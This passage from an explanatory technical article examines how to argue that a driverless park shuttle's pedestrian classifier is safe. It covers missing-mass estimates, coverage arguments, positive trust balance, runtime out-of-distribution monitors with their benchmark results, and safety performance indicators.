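How slowly the missing mass falls depends on the shape of the tail. In one fairly heavy case, the probability of the $j$-th most common type is proportional to $1/j^2$. The missing mass then falls with the square root of the number of encounters, so 100 times the data reduces it tenfold. Such a distribution would produce about 218 types seen once in 100,000 encounters, close to the shuttle's 240. If the shuttle's missing mass falls at this rate, and the miss rate on unseen types stays at 10%, the figures are:

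| Encounters | Time for one shuttle | Missing mass | Contribution to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 days | 0.24% | 0.00024 |
| 576,000 | 3 years | 0.10% | 0.00010 |
| 10 million | 55 years | 0.024% | 0.000024 |

After three years, the unseen types would still account for the entire target. A fleet of 55 shuttles could collect 10 million encounters in a year, but only if they all ran in places with the same mix of conditions as the park.

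A classifier may also keep failing on a type of condition after its developers have discovered it. Koopman warns that retraining on an edge case may not fix the problem, and cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### Estimates from real driving

There seems to be no published Good–Turing estimate of missing mass from real driving. The nearest work, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), examines whether a set of recordings includes every category of scenario. It treats this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of cereal someone must buy to get every toy in a set. The method adds an imaginary new category with a chosen probability and simulates how many scenarios a developer must record to see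 every category. Reversing the calculation gives the frequency above which a data set of a given size should contain every category, with a stated confidence.

A probability threshold for each type of encounter does not limit the types' combined probability. After 100,000 encounters, the shuttle's developer can be 95% confident of having met any given type whose probability is above 0.00003 per encounter. But 80 types just below that threshold would together account for about 0.24% of encounters. In Koopman's second world, every type would fall below such a threshold.

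A high coverage score can have a similar weakness, because a developer can cover everything on an incomplete list. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) collects more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD, a public set of motorway recordings, and shows that 100% coverage is possible under certain conditions. But it leaves the question of whether the data are complete to future research.

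Adee and colleagues used recordings to extend the list. They started with conditions that experts expected to make a laser-based detector miss vehicles, such as one object hiding another, and learned from data how likely a miss was under each combination of conditions. A statistical test then picked out scenes to which the model assigned a surprisingly low probability, including one of cars loaded on a trailer. Two experts examined those scenes and either attributed the result to chance or proposed a new condition, which the team added to the model before testing it again. The data were about 20,000 instances, mostly from European motorways.

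The shuttle's developer could use this method to look for the cause of unexplained misses. It depends on experts seeing something in the scene that they can name, so it might find the sprinkler spray but probably not the pale mortar. It also doesn't estimate the total probability of the conditions still undiscovered. In a later thesis, Adee concludes that complete ignorance of this sort can never be ruled out for vehicles in an open environment.

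*STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species. When a long run of random inputs has exposed no errors, it uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the risk that an error remains undiscovered. This works if an undiscovered error must belong to an undiscovered species. A pedestrian classifier doesn't meet this condition, because it can recognise 1,000 people in dark coats on a wet path and miss the next one.

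### What the coverage argument would need

Salay and Czarnecki propose a coverage argument that deals with the missing mass directly, by showing that cases neither in the data nor close enough to it for automatic labelling are too rare to matter. They do not work out how to quantify this mass.

If the classifier uses up half of the shuttle's limit in the covered cases and, in the worst case, misses everyone in the uncovered ones, the uncovered cases can make up at most one in 20,000 encounters. To support this bound, the developer could fix the rules for what counts as covered, draw new encounters at random, and have reviewers sort them as covered or uncovered. If about 60,000 encounters, or four months of service, all turned out to be covered, that would support the bound with 95% confidence.

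This is twice as long as the direct test without a miss, and the developer would still have to establish the miss rate in the covered cases. The advantage of the coverage argument is that its result can still hold after a software update, because it describes the park and the data, not the classifier.

It also needs reviewers who can tell when an encounter is not covered. They would recognise a dinosaur costume as uncovered but pass the pale mortar as ordinary paving. A random test of the classifier can reveal the mortar's effect even if nobody notices the mortar, because the test counts the classifier's misses.

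Finally, counting misses may understate the harm in the worst case. If the uncovered cases include people lying on the path, a miss there may injure someone ten times as often as an ordinary miss. To keep the same allowance for injuries, the developer would have to show that these cases were ten times rarer, which takes ten times as many encounters. Pal and colleagues account for such differences with a version of their measure that weights each type by its consequences.

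### Positive trust balance

If no affordable test can establish the claim before launch, a developer can wait, abandon the project or launch with some doubt. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) sets out terms for launching with some doubt. It describes a circular problem in which only large-scale operation can remove the uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale operation.

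For example, a developer might collect 100 million miles of road data, run 10 billion miles of simulation based on that data, and test for 10 million miles on real roads. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. Many such events together may occur often enough to invalidate a claim of one fatal accident per 100 million miles, even if the tests go perfectly.

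Many developers aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning that the car is safer than a human driver. Under a positive trust balance, the developer needs a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of reaching that goal at launch, but not high confidence. The approach has four parts:

- as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable
- rigorous engineering, including established safety standards for conventional software
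- feedback from operation, which the developer uses to fix problems and reduce uncertainty
- a strong safety culture

For feedback, Koopman and Wagner rely on safety performance indicators, which come from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. These indicators are measurements tied to specific parts of the safety case, and they include near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are useful because they happen far more often than injuries. At the permitted miss rate, the shuttle's classifier would miss about 18 people a year, but the shuttle would injure someone only about once every 55 years. If the miss rate doubled, an operator with another sensor or a reviewer to detect misses would probably notice within a year, while an operator who counted only injuries could take decades to notice.

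This approach is more honest than claiming proof that nobody has, but it requires less before launch, and people in the park bear the extra risk while the operator learns. Koopman and Wagner try to limit that risk. They argue that developers should not excuse low initial standards by promising later updates, or launch a car they suspect is unacceptably dangerous and then wait for several deaths before acting. Whether a company follows these rules depends heavily on its safety culture, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

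The operator is also supposed to build confidence through experience while fixing each problem promptly. These aims conflict because every fix creates a new version of the classifier with no experience. If misses occurred at the permitted rate, an operator who retrained after each one would start again about every 20 days. To count the earlier encounters as evidence, the operator would have to show that retraining had not made the classifier worse at recognising anyone else.

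## Detecting departures from the domain in operation

An operator who launches with incomplete evidence can limit the risk by checking throughout each journey whether the shuttle is still in the conditions that its safety claim covers. PAS 1883:2020 requires the automated driving system (ADS) to monitor itself and the attributes of its ODD while it drives. A component that does this checking is called a runtime monitor.

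The system has to monitor itself because the vehicle can change even when the park does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists faults that make a classifier's input unfamiliar, such as a camera that produces blurred images or a worn mounting that lets the sensor vibrate.

### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

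BSI describes several responses in its notes to the requirement. The ADS can lower its maximum speed, for example when rain starts, or switch to a degraded mode. A Level 3 system can ask the driver to take over. If conditions have changed significantly or are about to, the ADS can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stopped in a stable position. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may monitor the attributes instead.

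The shuttle has no driver, so it must slow down or stop, and stopping can also cause harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that San Francisco's fire department counted 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. They warn that a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash may then block a fire engine. In another case, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, lost track of the person, and dragged them underneath as it pulled over. So the developer has to analyse the safety of each response as well as the condition that triggers it.

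### Checking named attributes

The simplest monitor compares a sensor reading with a limit. For the shuttle, it could compare the rain sensor's reading with the limit of 10 mm/h. The monitor reacts more slowly if it averages readings over a longer interval. If a cloudburst of 120 mm/h starts on a dry day, a one-minute rolling average passes the limit after 5 seconds, by which time the shuttle has moved about 7 metres. A ten-minute average takes 50 seconds.

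Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed a more elaborate version for a car that parks itself. They started with the hazard of hitting a hidden pedestrian, worked backwards to the conditions that could cause it, and gave each condition a unit and limits. Fog, for example, is divided into five bands by visibility, with the thickest below 60 metres. During operation, the readings feed a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, which estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The car could therefore adjust its response gradually instead of reacting only when a reading crosses a limit.

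A program also learned tighter limits from simulated journeys. The results are plain rules that anyone can check, and two of the published rules conflict. At 60 km/h without rain, in the same light and fog, one rule puts the car inside its domain and the other puts it outside.

An attribute monitor can also trigger a change in the classifier instead of in the driving. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate confidence threshold for each type of weather can recover objects that a camera detector misses in bad weather, with a stated increase in false positives. Setting such thresholds requires images from each type of weather, and real ones are scarce. One public collection, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. If each counted as an independent encounter, even a result with no misses would show only that the miss rate in fog was below about 3%.

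Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors. But these monitors can check only measured conditions. Dario and colleagues built one for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The system's ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the image collection had no weather records, so the monitor checks only the aircraft's position and angles. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, those readings did not change, so the monitor could not detect the fog.

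The kernel-based boundary from the German Aerospace Center has the same limitation if an operator uses it as a monitor, because it depends on recorded parameters. On the shuttle, a rule-based monitor would react to sprinkler spray only if the spray wet the rain sensor, and it would have no reading for the pale mortar.

### Judging whether an image is familiar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether an input resembles the training data. It can detect an unanticipated condition, such as spray that nobody has named, if the condition makes the image unusual by the detector's measure. A check on named attributes can detect such a condition only by chance.

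The runway system has a simple detector that measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, the variety of pixel values) and number of edges in each image, and flags the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. If each measure flagged 1% of ordinary images, the four together would flag up to 4%. The detector might react to fog, which removes edges, but probably not to an unusual coat.

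Other detectors use the classifier's own output. A classifier with several categories calculates a raw score $z_c$ for each category $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The detector flags an image if the highest probability is below a threshold. Developers commonly choose the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass.

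Softmax compares the categories only with one another, so it ignores how high the raw scores are overall. Raw scores of 10 and 5 give a highest probability of 99.3%, and so do the much lower scores of 2 and −3. The energy score avoids this problem by using $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is about 10 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Neither method helps if the classifier mistakes a person behind the spray for background and gives "no pedestrian" a high score.

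Distance methods work on values from inside the network:

1. Pass the training images through the classifier and record the values at an inner layer. These values are the features $h(x)$ of each image $x$.
2. Calculate the average features $\mu_c$ for each category, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary together.
3. For a new image, calculate the distance to the nearest category average, and flag the image if the distance is too large.

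A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures each feature's deviation from the mean relative to that feature's usual spread. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance for a feature whose standard deviation is 2, but 16 for one whose standard deviation is 0.5.

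Departures from the domain are hard to detect because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. In a talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) describes an experiment in which a network learned six of ten categories of small photographs. Training moved the known categories away from the centre of the feature space. Most images from the four new categories stayed near the centre, but others were among the known ones, where a distance method cannot distinguish them.

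Density methods fit a probability distribution $P(x)$ to the training data and flag inputs for which $-\log P(x)$ is high. Reconstruction methods, such as the anomaly detector in the simulated braking system SMIRK, flag images that they reconstruct poorly. That detector's rejections of the road worker showed that a classifier can classify an unfamiliar image correctly.

### Results on image benchmarks

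Researchers usually test these methods on classifiers trained with ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They show the detector photographs of other things, called out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and count how many it accepts as familiar. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares a dozen methods on one network, Swin-T. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that some of these methods missed when they accepted 95% of familiar images. The images in the SSB-Hard and NINCO test sets resemble ImageNet categories more closely than those in iNaturalist and Textures.

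| Method | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 80.9 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 60.9 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 87.4 | 59.3 | 31.9 | 39.7 |
| A refined Mahalanobis distance | 84.1 | 51.1 | 12.1 | 40.7 |
| Reconstruction of features | 95.9 | 87.5 | 60.5 | 53.5 |
| The paper's own method | 70.0 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 42.9 |

A detector that accepted 95% of all images at random would miss 95%, so the reconstruction method did no better than chance on SSB-Hard.

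The ranking also depends on the network. For ResNet-50, an older network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average miss rates of 38% for the energy score, 51% for the highest softmax probability and 63% for a basic Mahalanobis distance on three collections of dissimilar images.

Larger networks can do much better, but the results still vary widely between collections. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a network with 305 million parameters. The best detector for each collection missed 1.2% of a set of plants and 16.9% of NINCO, but 65% of a new collection of 655 photographs. These photographs came from ImageNet's own validation set, where people had mislabelled them. One labelled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. The figures slightly overstate the detectors'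 performance, because the researchers chose the best one for each collection after seeing the results.

In another test, Rozumnyi and colleagues used networks that match images with text. They supplied the names of the 1,000 known categories and about 19,600 names that a language model had generated for similar things. The best network still missed 51% of the 655 photographs. When they supplied the correct names for the photographed things, it missed only 6%. The network could therefore separate most of the images when given the right names, but people can't supply names for conditions they haven't thought of.

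These percentages do not transfer directly to the shuttle, because the benchmarks test new categories, whereas a person in a mirrored raincoat belongs to a familiar category but looks unusual. Hodge and colleagues call a change in the categories or their meaning a semantic shift, and a change in the inputs that leaves the correct labels unchanged a covariate shift. The shuttle's developer would have to measure both in the park.

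### What familiar images cannot teach

Testing cannot make an OOD detector reliable against every possible novelty. Dietterich states that no method can guarantee detecting all of them.

The first concerns conditions that look alike. Let $P$ be the distribution of images from inside the domain, $Q$ the distribution from outside it, and $A$ the set of images that the detector accepts. Its false-alarm rate is $1-P(A)$ and its miss rate is $Q(A)$, so

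$$\text{false alarms} + \text{misses} = 1 - \big(P(A) - Q(A)\big) \ge \text{overlap of } P \text{ and } Q$$

Images taken in rain of 9 mm/h and 11 mm/h look much the same, though only the heavier rain is outside the shuttle's domain. The overlap is the probability that the distributions of images from inside and outside the domain have in common. If they overlap by 60%, a detector with 5% false alarms must miss at least 55% of the images from outside. This minimum holds however well the detector is trained, so reducing it requires another measurement, such as one from a rain gauge.

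The other argument applies even without overlap. Suppose nobody wore a mirrored raincoat while the developer was collecting images. The coat might be harmless in one possible park, where the monitor should accept it, and the start of a dangerous departure in another, where the monitor should reject it. Any training set without the coat, however large, could have come from either park, so a detector trained on it classifies the coat the same way in both and must be wrong in one.

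Learning is possible only with an extra assumption, for example that dangerous images always lie at least a minimum distance from familiar ones in the detector's feature space. Dietterich's experiment violated that assumption, because some novel photographs lay among known categories.

### Rare departures and frequent false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if departures from the domain are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 comes from outside the domain, and the detector flags 95% of those frames and 5% of all others. In a million frames, the result is:

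| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the domain | 999,900 | 49,995 |

About one alarm in 527 is genuine. At ten frames a second, the shuttle would record a million frames in 28 hours. It would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it would hardly move if it stopped for each one.

Catching every departure would add only five genuine alarms. To make half of the alarms genuine, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about one frame in 10,500 without losing any detections, but a stricter alarm threshold usually loses some detections. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic. A detector that missed 65% of unfamiliar frames, as the best one did on the mislabelled photographs, would give 35 genuine alarms alongside the same 49,995 false ones.

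### What combining frames can repair

An obvious improvement is to wait for several suspicious frames. Divide the million frames into 200,000 groups of five, and suppose the 100 outside frames fill 20 of these groups. The monitor raises an alarm if it flags at least four frames in a group. The benefit depends on whether its errors are independent:

| Errors within a group of five frames | Genuine alarms | False alarms |
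|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19.5 | 6 |
| The same in all five frames | 19 | 9,999 |

If the errors are independent from frame to frame, as with random camera noise, this rule almost solves the base-rate problem but delays alarms by half a second. If the errors persist, for example because a visitor's unusual hat looks strange in every frame, there are fewer alarms, but still only one in 527 is genuine.

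More sophisticated methods have the same limitation. Hodge and colleagues describe one that combines results from sliding windows of data with Fisher's method. In its basic form, each frame receives a value $p_i$, the share of familiar frames that look at least as unusual, and the method calculates

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Five independent frames with $p_i = 0.1$ would each pass a 5% test, but together they are about as unusual as a single frame with a value of 0.011. If the five frames are nearly copies of one another, the combined value is still 0.1, and the formula overstates how unusual they are.

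Combining frames also cannot reveal a condition that the detector consistently misses. If it treats the pale mortar as ordinary paving in one frame, it will probably do so in every frame on that path.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman and Widen consider it a basic difficulty that driverless vehicles must enforce their own operating limits. Traditionally, a safety case could assume a given environment because a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather, kept the system inside it. Without that person, the system has to detect when it has left its limits, and a machine-learning system may lack the feature it needs to do so. If few people in the training data wore yellow, the system may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The same missing feature can then cause the classifier's error and prevent the monitor from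 raising an alarm.

One reply is that the monitor need only prompt caution, so it does not have to identify the condition or even establish that the shuttle has left its domain. BSI's list of responses includes mild ones, such as reducing speed, that make false alarms tolerable. If false alarms covered 5% of the route and the shuttle halved its speed there, the journey would take 5% longer. The developer could then set a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a much less sensitive one for stopping.

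This reply is persuasive about false alarms, but it does not resolve the objection about silence. Something still has to trigger the caution, and a monitor that detects nothing unusual about the worker in yellow will not trigger it. Slowing down gives people more time to step aside and makes a collision less harmful, but it does not make the classifier recognise them.

Koopman and Widen conclude that a vehicle must be safe in whatever environment it encounters, so they remove the phrase about a given environment from their proposed definition of a safety case. A developer can accept much of this and still use an ODD, by keeping the classifier's claim relative to the domain and adding a separate claim about how the whole vehicle behaves when it leaves the domain, whether or not it detects the departure.

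### Safety performance indicators

Evidence from operation can also show that the claim itself was wrong. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this. Each one compares a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the indicator's claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

Lagging indicators count outcomes, such as injuries or system failures. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give earlier warning. For the shuttle, the share of frames that the OOD detector flags could be a leading indicator. A steady rise might mean that the park had changed, even if no single alarm was convincing.

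Near misses are another source of evidence, but a simple distance threshold can overlook them. In Dietterich's example, a car must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car records that it kept the required distance. To count this as a near miss, the monitor has to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, which Dietterich proposes as a research topic. The problem would be common on the shuttle's paths, where most people step aside.

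### Updating confidence in a cone detector

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) shows how an indicator can change the stated confidence in a claim. Its example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%.

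They express confidence as an "opinion" with three parts that add up to 1. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, these are

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The design-time tests give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

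In operation, the indicator looks at ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The ten results form a new opinion $\omega_{\text{SPI}}$, which updates the opinion $\omega$ about the claim:

$$\omega' = \neg\omega_{\text{SPI}} \boxtimes (\omega \oplus \omega_{\text{SPI}})$$

The operation $\oplus$ pools the old and new evidence. The penalty operation $\boxtimes$ then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that the indicator was violated.

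Suppose two of the ten frames are violations. Leaving out the added uncertainty, pooling the evidence barely changes the belief, from 0.956 to 0.955. The window's disbelief is 2/12, so if the penalty removes exactly that proportion of the belief, the belief falls to about 0.80. It would then take about 7,500 frames without a violation to bring it back to 0.95. Herd and Heinemann deliberately departed from ordinary statistics so that a violation would have an immediate effect. The resulting belief works as a warning signal, but it no longer estimates the share of cones that the network finds.

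Tests of the method used a driving simulator. In one scene, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. Over a run with repeated violations, uncertainty fell and belief settled at a lower level. Belief rose in a run without violations. A short night-time run provided too little evidence to remove all uncertainty.

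The indicator is less strict than the claim it monitors. A network that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never violate it, although its recall would be only 60%. Frames with no cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which Herd and Heinemann acknowledge and want to relax.

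A harder problem is that the true position of every cone is available only in the simulator. On a real road, a monitor that could detect every missed cone would be a better cone detector than the classifier it monitors. The shuttle's operator would have to rely on radar or human reviewers instead, and either would miss some errors.

### Changing the claim after a discovery

When an indicator casts doubt on a claim, Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could add human oversight or exclude certain scenarios, and that engineers could collect data and retrain. Waymo made this kind of change when it tightened its weather limits after the flood in San Antonio, though a single incident prompted it.

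If reviewers of the shuttle's misses notice the sprinkler spray, the developer can exclude it from the ODD. A simple rule can then use the sprinkler timetable to check for spray, which only an OOD detector might have caught before.

The pale mortar is a harder case because the reviewers may never identify it. But radar could still show that the classifier had begun to miss more people on one path. The operator could then withdraw the claim for that path and close it to the shuttle without knowing the cause.
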